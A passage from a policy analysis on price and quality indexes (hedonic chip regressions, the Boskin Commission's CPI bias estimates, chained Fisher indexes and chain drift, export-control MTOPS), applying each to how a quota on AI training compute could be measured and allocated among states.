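Pakes still favors hedonic indexes, because an index requires predicted prices, not the value of each feature. Suppose a regression predicts that last year's computer, which sold for $1,000, would sell for $800 this year. A buyer with $200 less to spend could buy the same computer, if it were still sold, and might prefer a newer one. So the predicted $200 fall, if anything, understates the buyer's gain. In his study of personal computers from 1995 to 1999, the hedonic index fell 15 to 19 percent a year, while matched-model indexes hardly moved.

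This defense is weaker for the regression with nine measures. If a better design raised both SPEC scores by 10 percent and left the other measures unchanged, the two benchmark coefficients would nearly cancel. The estimated value of the improvement would be about 7 percent of the price in the first pair of years and slightly below zero in the other three pairs. Neither regression gives a believable value for a general gain in performance, so this one's 8.77 percent a year may be too low, just as the other's 45.11 percent may be too high.

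### The producer index since 2018

The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted the time-dummy method for desktop microprocessors starting with its January 2018 data. Its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) describes a regression that covers two adjacent quarters and always includes the PassMark score. The agency can add any of seven characteristics, such as cores, clock speeds and power use. It selects the characteristics and estimates the regression again every quarter, so the selection can change as chips change.

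The agency selects the characteristics by cross-validation, which aims to find the set that predicts prices with the smallest errors. It tests each regression on data that were not used to estimate it. In Sawyer and So's version, a computer divides the chips at random into ten groups, estimates the regression on nine of them and predicts prices in the tenth. Each group is the test group once, and the whole procedure runs 500 times.

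For January 2018, cross-validation selected the number of cores and the number of threads (instruction sequences that a chip can run at once). The regression had 81 observations and showed a price rise of 0.71 percent. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about 11 percent to a rise of about 13 percent. The PassMark coefficient was too small to distinguish from zero.

An index can include a benchmark and still fail to count improvements in it. When Sawyer and So applied the method to earlier data, the PassMark coefficient was negative in every comparison from the start of 2016 to the third quarter of 2017.

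In the same exercise, prices fell 10.95 percent a year from early 2009 to late 2017. A different selection rule gave 10.69 percent, although the two rules chose the same characteristics in only 16 of 34 comparisons. If its desktop chips had been adjusted this way, the official microprocessor index would have fallen 39 percent between January 2009 and March 2015, instead of 31 percent. The paper concludes that the official index probably understated the fall, but not dramatically.

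The Bureau of Labor Statistics extended the method to server chips in July 2018. Its regression for these chips includes a SPEC rate score instead of PassMark, and its first estimate was no change in price (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors*, 2018). For notebook chips, the bureau reported a first estimate of −3.12 percent, from a regression with seven selected variables and only 43 observations.

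In January 2024 the agency corrected a bias that comes from working with logarithms. A regression on log prices predicts an average log price, and converting that back into dollars gives less than the average price. The shortfall grows with the spread of prices around the prediction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) gives the corrected formula:

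price change = e^δ × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1

τ is the average of e^(residual) in each quarter, where a residual is a chip's actual log price minus its predicted log price. If δ is −0.02, τ₁ is 1.03 and τ₂ is 1.02, the uncorrected price change is −2.0 percent and the corrected change is −2.9 percent. If τ is the same in both quarters, the correction has no effect.

### Small samples

The agency's regression treats new, continuing and discontinued chips alike, although under static pricing almost all price change comes from chips that enter or leave. Adams and Sawyer (*Business Economics*, 2025) tested whether a more detailed regression would do better. They created large artificial populations of chips that resembled Intel's, drew samples of realistic size and compared each sample's index with the full population's.

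The simple time-dummy regression had the smallest average error of the hedonic methods. It did better even when the target was the population result of a regression with separate terms for chips that enter and leave. The more detailed regression can capture more of the price change, but its extra terms make its estimates less stable. It became more accurate than the simple regression only at about 500 observations, and the real data for the main test had 183.

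The remaining error is large. In the main test, the hedonic methods estimated quarterly price falls of between 1.7 and 2.1 percent, and the simple regression's typical error was more than 1 percentage point. In a simulation based on 2014 data, where prices fell less, an index that always showed zero change came closer to three of the four targets than any hedonic method did.

### The effect on a compute unit

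Suppose the capability that AI developers get from a unit of compute grows as fast as one of these chip indexes falls, and a regulator tightens a quota of 1,000 units each year to offset the growth. After four years, the quota is 91 units using the rate from the SPEC speed regression and 693 using the rate from the regression with nine measures. The chip rates only illustrate the size of the disagreement, since a price index can also fall for reasons unrelated to quality.

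Specialists with no quota at stake made these estimates from the same chips and prices. AI developers whose allowances depended on the index would have reason to argue for the measure that showed the slowest growth.

A regulator could narrow the range by choosing a broad benchmark in advance. When Sawyer and So required PassMark in every regression, estimated price declines ranged from about 9 to 17 percent a year. Those estimates use different data and run to 2017, so the benchmark may not explain all of the narrowing. The negative PassMark coefficients show that the rule would also have to state how much a given gain on the benchmark counts, because a regression on a small sample might assign that gain no value.

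## The Boskin Commission and the dispute over quality change

By the mid-1990s, slightly under a third of US federal spending rose automatically with the consumer price index, mostly pensions and above all Social Security. Income tax brackets also rose with the index, so that inflation alone would not push people into higher tax rates. If the index overstated inflation, pensions and tax brackets rose faster than prices, so pensioners received more and taxpayers paid less than they would have with an accurate index.

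In January 1995, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the CPI overstated inflation by perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year (quoted in Hulten 1997, *Quality Change in the CPI*). That June, the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin, to estimate the bias and recommend changes. The other members were Ellen Dulberger, Robert Gordon, Zvi Griliches and Dale Jorgenson. Dulberger had worked on IBM's computer price index, and Griliches's 1961 article had brought hedonic methods into the debate over official statistics. The group had no research budget, so its report was mostly a survey of other people's studies, as Gordon (2006) acknowledges in *The Boskin Commission Report*.

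### An estimate of 1.1 points a year

The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) estimated that the US Consumer Price Index overstated increases in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Of the 1.1 points, 0.4 came from ignoring people's switch to goods that had become relatively cheaper, 0.1 from ignoring their move to discount stores, and 0.6 from quality change and new products.

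Overstating inflation by about one percentage point a year adds up quickly. If a pension of $1,000 a month follows an index that rises 3 percent a year, it pays $1,426 a month after 12 years. If true inflation was 1.9 percent, $1,253 a month would have kept its buying power.

The Congressional Budget Office calculated for the commission that a bias of 1.1 points would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006. It also calculated that a correction of one point would shrink the 2006 deficit by $134.9 billion, of which $64.4 billion would come from lower spending on indexed programs, $44.5 billion from higher taxes and $26.1 billion from lower interest payments. Anyone who accepted the estimate and wanted the index to track living costs therefore had to accept lower future benefits and higher future taxes.

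### How the commission arrived at 0.6

The commission divided the index into 27 categories and estimated how much quality improvement the index missed in each, including the effect of adding new products late. It estimated zero bias in eight categories, such as fuels and tobacco, and concluded that the index overstated price increases in the other 19.

The commission's highest estimate was 5.6 percent a year, for appliances and electronics. This was an average of 3 percent for appliances, 4 percent for radio, television and video equipment, and 15 percent for personal computers. Much of the evidence came from Gordon's own comparisons of models in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Part of the problem was that the index added new products late. Americans were buying room air conditioners in large numbers by 1951, but the index left them out until 1964. It added video recorders in 1987, after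 their price had dropped from $1,000 to $200.

For doctors and hospitals, the commission relied largely on two studies, one of heart attacks and one of cataract surgery. Each implied that a conventional index overstated price growth by about 4.5 percent a year, because it priced the treatment and did not account for better results for the patient. The commission chose an estimate of 3 percent a year for the overstatement across all doctors' and hospital services.

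There was almost no research on food, so the commission estimated how much extra a shopper would pay to choose from a modern supermarket instead of one from 30 years earlier. It settled on 20 percent for fresh produce, mainly because of the wider choice in winter, and 10 percent for other food eaten at home. Spread over 30 years, 20 percent comes to 0.6 percent a year.

Brent Moulton and Karin Moses, both of the BLS, sorted the 27 estimates by the evidence behind them. The first three columns below follow their 1997 paper, *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index*. The last column multiplies the commission's weight for each category by its estimated bias.

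| Basis of the estimate | Categories | Share of the index | Contribution to the bias, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of some items in the category | 6 | 11% | 0.34 |
| The commission's own calculations | 4 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Judgement, without data | 9 | 31% | 0.11 |
| Set at zero | 8 | 18% | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.61, the commission's total, only if the bias is 0.59 percent for used cars and 1.20 percent for entertainment goods, the figures that Moulton and Moses print. The copy of the report on the Social Security Administration's website has 1.59 and 2.00 instead. Those figures would raise the total to 0.64, and they do not fit the commission's own explanation of the two biases.

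Estimates made without data therefore supply less than a fifth of the 0.6 points. More than a quarter, about 0.17 points, comes from extending the findings on heart attacks and cataracts to medicine in general. The commission also added about 0.07 points by weighting appliances and electronics at 2.13 percent of spending instead of the 0.8 percent they had in the index. The index weights dated from 1982 to 1984, when households bought hardly any computers.

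### Objections from the statisticians

Moulton and Moses found the evidence of upward bias convincing for medical care and appliances. For other categories, their rough calculations mostly gave smaller estimates than the commission's.

For fresh produce, they treated the strawberry in November as a new product, distinct from the strawberry in June. If the demand curve is a straight line, the gain to buyers from a new product is roughly

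gain as a share of spending = 0.5 × new product's share of spending ÷ price elasticity

Price elasticity here is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, a gain of 20 percent means that new varieties and out-of-season produce must make up 40 percent of all spending on produce. If the commission were right, fruit consumption should have grown by about 25 percent of its 1995 level over the 20 years for which Moulton and Moses had data. It grew by 14 percent, and the largest increase was in bananas, which shops already sold all year round. Vegetable consumption grew by 27 percent, close to the required 29 percent, though Moulton and Moses suspected that health advice explained part of the growth.

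Housing mattered more, because shelter made up 28 percent of the index. Between 1976 and 1993, average rents had risen about 1 percent a year faster than the rent index. The commission believed that apartments had become at least 20 percent larger over those years, which would explain the gap, and it added 0.25 percent a year for air conditioning and other improvements. Moulton and Moses cited housing surveys suggesting an increase in size of about 6 percent. If that figure was right, the BLS had already attributed too much of the rise in rents to quality, and a small downward bias was more likely than an upward one.

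They also argued that critics underestimated how much quality adjustment the index already contained. Price collectors had to replace about 4 percent of items each month, and some 30 percent over a year. In the goods and services covered by the study, these replacements accounted for 1.09 points of the 2.16 percent price rise in 1995. Even without a regression, the BLS often attributed part of a price difference to quality. Suppose a replacement costs 5 percent more than the old item, while prices of similar goods have risen 2 percent. One common method counts 2 points as inflation and the remaining 3 points as better quality. If the seller used the new model's introduction to raise the price, some of those 3 points are inflation and the index is too low.

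The commission worried about the opposite case, in which the BLS compares a replacement directly with the old item and misses an improvement. It reasoned that since most goods get better, such comparisons must push the index up. Moulton and Moses replied with an example in which replacements range evenly from 25 percent worse to 75 percent better, and the BLS compares directly only when the difference is under 25 percent. Replacements are then 25 percent better on average, but the ones the BLS compares directly are on average no better or worse than the items they replace.

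According to The New York Review of Books, some economists believed the agency might overestimate quality improvements by as much as the commission thought it underestimated them.

Katharine Abraham, who headed the BLS, and others objected that the commission had neglected losses of quality. Moulton and Moses mention shops with fewer helpful sales staff and service stations that had begun to charge for air. The commission had discussed such losses in its report but considered them less common than improvements. Its main example was more restricted access to doctors under managed health care, and it argued that few patients would give up recent medical advances to get the old access back. That may well be true of medicine, but it does not show whether improvements outweighed losses at shops or telephone companies. The commission did not estimate a net loss of quality for 1996 in any of the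 27 categories.

### Gordon's defense and his revision

Gordon responded to the charge of guesswork by arguing that assuming zero bias is also a guess. When nobody has studied a category, that assumption has no better support than an estimate borrowed from a similar category. He gave the example of the jet airplane. Nobody will ever measure its value to travelers exactly, but economists know that it is greater than zero.

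The jet is a favorable example because it was a new product, and both sides agreed that leaving out new products biases a cost-of-living index upward. Ordinary quality change can be positive or negative, so an assumption of zero is easier to defend for a category such as furniture.

Ten years later, Gordon himself reduced the 0.6-point estimate to 0.4. His subsequent research on clothing and rented housing had found that the index understated price increases for much of the twentieth century, though by less after 1985. These two categories, which were among those Moulton and Moses had disputed, had contributed about 0.12 points to the original estimate, so a cut of 0.2 implies that together they biased the index downward. Gordon still raised the total for 1995–96 to between 1.2 and 1.3 points, because new data showed that the commission had underestimated the effect of consumers switching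 between goods.

Triplett's work on when sellers raise prices had given the critics one of their main arguments. In *The Boskin Commission Report After a Decade* (2006), he too judged that the commission may have overstated the bias from quality change. He also credited the commission with prompting outside reviews of consumer price indexes in countries that had never had one.

### The National Research Council panel

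A National Research Council expert panel examined the same issues in *At What Price?* (2002). The panel agreed that the BLS should adjust most categories for quality, but its members disagreed about whether the index should measure the cost of living.

Mobile phones show how a cost-of-living index differs from one that only tracks the price of a set of goods. Their arrival made some people better off for the same money and in that sense lowered the cost of living, but it did not clearly lower the general level of prices. The panel thought that when an ordinary product improves, supporters of either index would judge the adjustment methods the same way. The choice of index therefore matters most for new kinds of products.

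The panel used gasoline to show when adjustment is easy. If a new fuel takes every car 25 percent further per gallon and changes nothing else, the price of driving a mile falls by 20 percent, say from 5 cents to 4. The statistician only has to price miles instead of gallons. An algorithm that gets 25 percent more capability from each operation would be just as easy to adjust for if capability had a unit like the mile.

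The panel was cautious about extending hedonic methods because most products have several characteristics. Statisticians cannot always observe the qualities that buyers care about. Buyers also differ in what they value, so relative prices can shift when the mix of buyers changes, even if the products stay the same. A new feature has no earlier price to compare with. The panel expected any method of quality adjustment to remain partly improvised, and it wanted the BLS to weigh the errors of adjusting against the errors of not adjusting in each case.

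The agency's early experience supports that advice. From 1999 it had extra money to extend hedonic adjustment to more consumer goods. Liegey reports that the adjustment would have raised the index for audio products by about 1.4 percent in 1998 and lowered the index for video equipment by about 0.2 percent over six months of 1999. Both effects are far smaller than the commission's 4 percent a year for such goods, and the audio effect has the opposite sign. The comparison is rough because the commission's figure also covered the late arrival of new products, while the BLS applied its regressions only when a sampled item needed replacing.

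### Later estimates of the bias

Lebow and Rudd (2001), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reviewed the evidence again in *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index* and put the total bias at 0.6 points. Gordon had reached almost the same number a year earlier in *The Boskin Commission Report and its Aftermath*, counting changes the BLS had announced for 2000 to 2002.

| Estimate | Applies to | Total bias, points a year | Quality and new products |
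|---|---|---|---|
| Boskin Commission, 1996 | 1995–96 | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6) | 0.6 |
| Gordon, 2000 | after the changes of 2000–02 | 0.65 | not stated |
| Lebow and Rudd, 2001 | 2001 | 0.6 (0.1 to 1.2) | about 0.3 |
| Gordon, 2006 | 1995–96, revised | 1.2 to 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Gordon, 2006 | 2006 | 0.8 | not stated |

Gordon thought his last figure should be at least 1.0 with full credit for new products and longer lives. All the estimates show the index rising too fast. Estimates of the part due to quality differ by a factor of two, and Lebow and Rudd's range for the total runs from almost no bias to more than the commission's central figure.

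### What became of the correction

The commission suggested that Congress could subtract some or all of the bias from the index when it raised benefits and tax brackets, a proposal that became known as "CPI minus X". Time's *The Inflation Myth* said that a more accurate measure would take the country a long way toward a balanced budget by 2002. The Texas Observer (1996) concluded that Social Security benefits would fall below what existing law promised. AARP, the main lobby for retired people, campaigned against the proposal in Congress. Some members who had been sympathetic lost interest, and Congress never enacted it.

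Gordon (2006) observed in conference slides, *The Boskin Commission One Decade Later*, that the commission had tried to measure the bias and urge a correction at the same time. Combining the two gave opponents an obvious reason to distrust the measurement.

The BLS meanwhile kept changing its methods, partly under plans that predated the report. Gordon estimated that the bias fell from 1.1 to 0.65 points. Pensions grew more slowly as a result, as they would have under a smaller version of CPI minus X. That proposal was openly a budget measure and failed, whereas the BLS could make technical changes without Congress voting on a number. Because this route is convenient for a government, the people affected need some protection against a manipulated index.

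A compute index would have the same power to redistribute. If it showed faster algorithmic progress, every developer's physical allowance would shrink, and the developers that had planned the largest training runs would lose the most. Three features of the consumer price index help keep it usable under this kind of pressure, and each would need changes to work for compute.

Moulton and Moses could challenge the commission's figure for apartment size because the commission had published it along with its reasoning. An agency in charge of a compute index should likewise publish its formula, its weights and every model's score, so that outsiders can find mistakes. It would have to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. An outside auditor with access to the questions should therefore recompute the index. The BLS also complained that no mechanical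 monthly procedure could reproduce the commission's estimates. A quota needs such a procedure even more, because allowance holders would contest every judgement.

The BLS independently chooses how to measure prices, and Congress decides which payments follow the index. A compute regime could divide the work the same way, with a statistical body measuring capability per operation and the regulator deciding how closely the quota follows that measure. A regulator that wanted a looser quota would then have to announce its own "index minus X" instead of pressuring the statisticians.

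Independence from the regulated firms would be harder to achieve. In 1996 the BLS collected prices for about 71,000 goods and services from 22,000 outlets, so no single seller had much influence on the result. A compute index would depend on a few developers that also held the allowances, so the agency would need the right to test their models itself. If the quota applied to states, the agency would have to be independent of their governments as well.

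The BLS does not revise the monthly index after publication, because contracts and benefits depend on it, so mistakes stay in the level of the index. Until the early 1980s, the BLS measured homeowners' costs partly by house prices and mortgage rates. It then switched to the rent that a home would fetch, but did not revise the earlier figures. The version used for Social Security stayed 4.7 percent higher than it would have been under the new method. Economists at the US Treasury estimated that the extra benefits, with interest, had added $271 billion to the national debt by 1996.

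The same thing would happen to a compute cap. Suppose capability per operation triples in a year but the agency reports a factor of 3.3. A cap of 10^25 FLOP falls to 3.03 × 10^24 instead of 3.33 × 10^24. The cap stays 9 percent too low even if every later measurement is accurate.

The Boskin Commission proposed a second index, published annually and open to revision whenever better data arrived. A compute regulator could use a similar series to correct the next period's cap without changing past allowances. This would work well if the cap had been too low, since developers could train larger models later. But if it had been too high, someone might already have trained a model that the correct cap would have ruled out, and tightening the cap the following year would not remove that model.

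## Chained indexes: keeping weights current as computers get cheaper

The computer price index introduced in 1985 corrected one error in US GDP but worsened another. Until 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis calculated real GDP, which is a country's output with price changes taken out, by valuing every year's output at the prices of a single base year. As computers got cheaper, firms bought far more of them, but each one still counted at its base-year price, so computers had too much weight in GDP growth after the base year.

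Steindel's *Chain-weighting* illustrates the problem with an economy that makes only potato chips and computers. From 1977 to 1992, output of potato chips rises from 10,000 bags to 13,000, and the price per bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Every five years, the number of computers produced doubles and their price halves, so the economy goes from producing one computer at $10,000 to eight at $1,250 each. Total output grows by 253 percent at 1977 prices, but by only 53 percent at 1992 prices.

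The real accounts had the same problem. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (the US national accounts), calculated US output growth in 1998 using prices from four different years. Growth was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices.

Economists call this substitution bias. Buyers switch to products whose relative prices fall, so an old price list tends to overvalue the fastest-growing products. For years before the base year, the list usually understates growth because it gives those products too little weight. US manufacturing grew 1.7 percent a year from 1977 to 1987 at 1987 prices, but 2.7 percent with up-to-date weights, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*.

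### Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher

A quota that covers several types of chip needs a weight for each type, just as GDP needs a price for each product. Suppose a country has two types, with these invented numbers:

| | Units, year 1 | Price, year 1 | Units, year 2 | Price, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chip | 100 | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| Newer chip | 10 | 20 | 40 | 5 |

A quantity index compares the units in the two years and uses prices only as weights. The Laspeyres index uses the old prices, the Paasche index uses the new ones, and the Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two. If p is a price, q is a number of units and Σ means a sum over all types of chip:

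Laspeyres = Σp₁q₂ ÷ Σp₁q₁ = (10 × 100 + 20 × 40) ÷ (10 × 100 + 20 × 10) = 1,800 ÷ 1,200 = 1.50

Paasche = Σp₂q₂ ÷ Σp₂q₁ = (9 × 100 + 5 × 40) ÷ (9 × 100 + 5 × 10) = 1,100 ÷ 950 = 1.16

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(1.50 × 1.16) = 1.32

At year 1 prices, a newer chip counts as much as two older ones, so adding 30 of them raises the total a lot. At year 2 prices, it counts as only five ninths of an older one, so the same 30 add much less. Triplett explained the bureau's choice of the Fisher index in a note published with Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*. Both years' prices are equally valid for valuing the change, so it is common sense to average the two results, and the geometric mean is the preferred average in economic theory.

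A compute regulator has less reason to take a middle figure. If a newer chip does twice the work of an older one in both years, the country's computing power has risen by exactly 50 percent, whatever has happened to prices. Steindel defends current prices with the example of a factory that switches from widgets to computers in a year when both sell for the same amount. He argues that real output has not increased, because only the labels on the boxes have changed. That is sensible for GDP, but a regulator would want to know that the factory had started making computers.

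A quota should therefore weight chips by what they can do, but these weights can also change over time. For example, a training method that uses less precise arithmetic might double what newer chips accomplish and do nothing for older ones. The regulator would then have an old and a new set of weights and face the same choice of formula. The examples below use prices, but the arithmetic is the same for capability weights.

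### The 1996 revision of GDP

In January 1996 the BEA switched its main measures of output and prices to chained Fisher indexes. A chained index compares each year only with the year before and multiplies the results. If output grows by a factor of 1.32 in one year and 1.10 in the next, it grows by a factor of 1.32 × 1.10 ≈ 1.45 over both. Each year-to-year comparison can use a Laspeyres, Fisher or other formula, according to the glossary of the Brookings Institution's *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (2018).

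The Bureau of Economic Analysis changed some definitions and source data in the same revision. The last column below gives its estimate of how much the new index alone changed growth.

| Period | Old growth rate, % a year | Revised growth rate, % a year | Effect of the new index, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1987 | 3.1 | 3.4 | +0.3 |
| 1987–1994 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| 1959–1994 | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
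| Expansion from early 1991 to the third quarter of 1995 | 3.1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The old measure used 1987 prices, so it understated growth before 1987 and overstated it afterwards, as substitution bias predicts. The effect was larger for business equipment, the category that includes computers. The revision lowered the category's estimated growth for 1987 to 1994 from 6.9 to 4.9 percent a year, and the new index accounted for 1.4 percentage points of the difference.

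Using one year's prices for every period can also distort comparisons unrelated to computers. In *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, Landefeld and Parker note that the fixed-weight accounts exaggerated the drop in US output after the Second World War because they valued the canceled military production at recent prices for defense equipment, which were much higher than the prices of the time.

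Some commentators disliked the new figures' lower growth rates for the 1990s because they believed high technology was speeding up the economy and the figures would hide it. Steindel replied that measured growth in recent years would have fallen anyway if the bureau had just moved its base year from 1987 to 1992. In 2000, Whelan cited three studies that found high technology was central to the faster productivity growth since the mid-1990s. These studies supported the commentators' view of technology, but that was no reason to keep valuing computers at 1987 prices.

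Chaining also ended the revisions to past growth rates that occurred each time the base year changed. When the bureau moved the base year from 1982 to 1987, average annual growth for 1982 to 1988 fell by 0.3 percentage points, without any new information about those years. With a chained index, the choice of base year has no effect on growth rates. Chaining would help a quota too, because states could not argue over which base year suited them best.

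### Components that do not add up

Statisticians usually convert a chained index back into dollars by multiplying it by actual spending in a base year. In the chip example, year 1 spending was 1,200, and multiplying by the Fisher index gives 1,581 for year 2. Doing the same for each type separately gives 1,000 for the older chips, whose number did not change, and 800 for the newer ones, whose number rose from 10 to 40. These add up to 1,800, which is 219 more than the total calculated for all chips together.

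The parts don't add up to the total, even when every figure is correct, because the total uses an average of old and new prices, while each part on its own needs no weights and keeps its year 1 price. The gap grows with distance from the base year. Whelan added up the 24 categories of US equipment investment in 1992 dollars and got 15 percent more than the official total for 1998 and 46 percent more for 1960.

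This misleads professional economists. Whelan's correct calculation shows that real GDP excluding computers grew 3.2 percent a year for 1996 to 1998, while the natural method of subtracting real computer output from real GDP gives 2.1 percent. Similarly, firms spent only 34 percent of their equipment budgets on information-processing equipment in 1998, but it appeared to make up half of real equipment investment. Before the change, the Bureau of Economic Analysis consulted users of its statistics, who generally supported removing the bias, though some were concerned about losing totals that equal the sum of their parts.

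The loss is more serious for a quota. Suppose state A owns all the older chips, state B owns all the newer ones, and a treaty caps the world at 1,600 chained units. The world total is 1,581, which is within the cap, but the national counts of 1,000 for A and 800 for B add up to 1,800. If the treaty had allotted 1,000 units to A and 600 to B, B would exceed its allotment by 200 units even though the world total was within the cap. The states also could not agree on their shares, since A would have 63 percent of the world total and B would have 51 percent.

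National accountants get around this by publishing each component's contribution to growth, which does add up. Whelan gives the formula, and it amounts to using one common weight for each product:

weight = old price + new price ÷ P

P is the Fisher price index, which is 0.696 in the chip example. The weight is 10 + 9 ÷ 0.696 = 22.9 for an older chip and 20 + 5 ÷ 0.696 = 27.2 for a newer one, so a newer chip counts as 1.19 older ones. At that ratio, the world total rises 32 percent, from about 112 older-chip equivalents to 147, the same increase as in the Fisher index. State A has 100 and state B has 47, which this time add up to the world total.

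However, the regulator can calculate these weights only after year 2 ends, because they depend on that year's prices and quantities. They also cover only one link of the chain. Each later year has its own weights, so the sums need not agree across years.

### Chain drift

A chained index can differ from a direct comparison of the first and last years because it also depends on what happened in between. This difference is called chain drift.

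Suppose two types of chip both cost 10 in year 1. The price of the first type drops to 5 in year 2 and returns to 10 in years 3 and 4, while the price of the second stays at 10 throughout. Three states each hold ten chips of each type in years 1, 2 and 4. In year 3, the second state lends out eight chips of the first type and the third borrows 20. All three start with a count of 200.

| State | Chips of the first type in year 3 | Chained count, year 3 | Chained count, year 4 |
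|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Lends eight | 2 | 133 | 221 |
| Borrows 20 | 30 | 365 | 183 |

In year 4 the three states own the same chips, and prices are back where they started, but their counts differ by up to 21 percent. The lender's chips left in a year when the index still partly used the low price of year 2, so its count was multiplied by 0.66. They came back at the full price, which multiplied the count by 1.67. Together the two changes multiply the count by 1.11 instead of 1.

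The lender would exceed a limit of 210, but its neighbors would not. A state could also cause drift deliberately by borrowing chips at the right moment, as the third state does. It would need a lot of unused allowance in year 3, when its count reaches 365, but a smaller loan would still lower its later count somewhat.

Drift is usually small when prices move steadily in one direction, as computer prices mostly have. It is largest when prices go up and down repeatedly, and frequent linking then increases it. Rental prices for AI chips can rise and fall with demand, so a monthly chained count based on them would be a poor choice.

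A regulator can avoid drift by comparing every year directly with the base year, so that the same chips always give the same count under the same weights. But this removes the link between neighboring years that lets new chips enter the index, and the comparison becomes harder to interpret as fewer of the base-year chips remain in use. Statisticians also use multilateral indexes, which average comparisons among all the years in a set. This removes the drift within that set, but adding another year can change the earlier results.

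### Weights that arrive late

A Fisher index for this year requires this year's prices and quantities, which take time to collect. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) therefore first published its growth figure for 1995 using 1994 weights and updated it later in 1996. The BEA reported that this revision, which also included other new data, left growth for 1994 and 1995 unchanged and raised growth for 1993 by 0.1 percentage points.

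The chained consumer price index has the same difficulty every month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published it alongside the ordinary index since 2002, partly in response to substitution bias, which accounted for 0.4 points of the Boskin Commission's estimate. Its final version uses a Törnqvist formula. Whelan explains that this formula averages the components' growth rates, weighting each by its average share of spending in the two periods. The result is very close to a Fisher index.

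The agency knows this month's prices within weeks, but data on what households bought take much longer. It therefore publishes an initial estimate of the chained index based on older spending patterns, revises it over the following months and makes it final about a year later. The ordinary index, which is used to adjust pensions, is not revised this way.

Congress nevertheless chose the chained index for adjusting income tax brackets from 2018. Under the law, the adjustment uses the latest values available when the agency first publishes its August figure. A later revision does not change brackets already set, although it can affect the next year's. If the brackets are slightly wrong for one year, taxpayers pay slightly too much or too little.

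Revising weights is a bigger problem when a limit carries penalties. Suppose a state may hold 1,000 units and owns 490 newer chips with a provisional weight of 2.0 each. Its count is 980, so it complies. If better data then raise the weight to 2.1, the count becomes 1,029. The state is now in breach without having bought another chip, and it had no way of knowing this would happen when it ordered the chips.

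The regulator could allow a tolerance of, say, 5 percent, which would cover this case, but states would soon plan to use it, and the cap would in effect be 5 percent higher. Freezing the provisional weight until the next period is fairer to the state, but it allows 29 more units than the treaty intended in the meantime.

### A conversion table for each quota period

The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to stop chaining within a quota period. Before each period, which might last three years, the regulator publishes a table with one weight for each type of chip. A state multiplies the number of chips it has of each type by that type's weight and adds up the results. National counts then sum to the world total, two states with the same chips have the same count, and no revision can put a state over the limit partway through the period. The regulator links the old table to the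 new one only when the period ends.

Within each period this is a fixed-weight index, so it brings back, for a few years at a time, the problem that led the BEA to abandon fixed weights in 1996. Some countries have long linked their GDP series in a similar way. Landefeld and Parker object that such a series is still inaccurate when prices move sharply, and that the years on either side of a weight change are not comparable. AI chips may well change fast enough for both objections to matter. A chip released mid-period also needs a weight before anyone has much experience with it, and its buyers would argue for a low one.

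The hardest part is changing from the old table to the new one. In year 2 of the first example, state A has 100 older chips and state B has 40 newer ones. The old table uses year 1 prices, so a newer chip counts as two older ones. The new table uses year 2 prices, so a newer chip counts as five ninths of an older one. Both states are at their limits under the old table, and the regulator multiplies every limit by 122 ÷ 180 to keep the world at its cap.

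| | Count, old table | Limit, old table | Count, new table | Limit, new table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| State B | 80 | 80 | 22 | 54 |
| World | 180 | 180 | 122 | 122 |

Although neither state has bought or sold anything, state A is now 47 percent over its limit, and state B has room to more than double its holdings.

The regulator could instead convert each state's limit using that state's own chips, which gives A a limit of 100 and B a limit of 22. This pushes no state into breach, but the limits would again depend on history, specifically on which chips each state owned at the changeover. States would try to stock up beforehand on chips whose weight was about to rise.

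A third option is to let A keep its chips until they wear out but not buy more. If B then fills its new allowance, the world total reaches 154, or 26 percent above the cap. The states would have to choose among these rules before they knew which chips would gain or lose weight, because afterwards each would support the rule that favored its own stock.

Shorter periods keep the weights closer to current conditions and make each changeover smaller, but they give states less time to plan. A data center takes years to build and pay for, so a state that orders one needs to know how its chips will count for at least that long.

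## Performance units in export controls and shared scientific computing

A regulator who wanted a table of weights for different chips could build on existing ones. The United States and its allies have used such weights since the early 1990s to decide which computers need an export license. Physicists use another set to share the computing work of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. Neither set depends on market prices, so a price cut cannot change how much a chip counts.

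### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

Exporters first had to calculate a computer's Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Each processor's contribution was

theoretical performance = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96)

where "bits" is the length of the numbers the processor works on. An operation on 64-bit numbers therefore counted as 1, and an operation on 32-bit numbers as two thirds. When processors shared memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 percent, a rough allowance for the time they lose in working together. Four processors that each performed 1,000 million 64-bit operations a second came to 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

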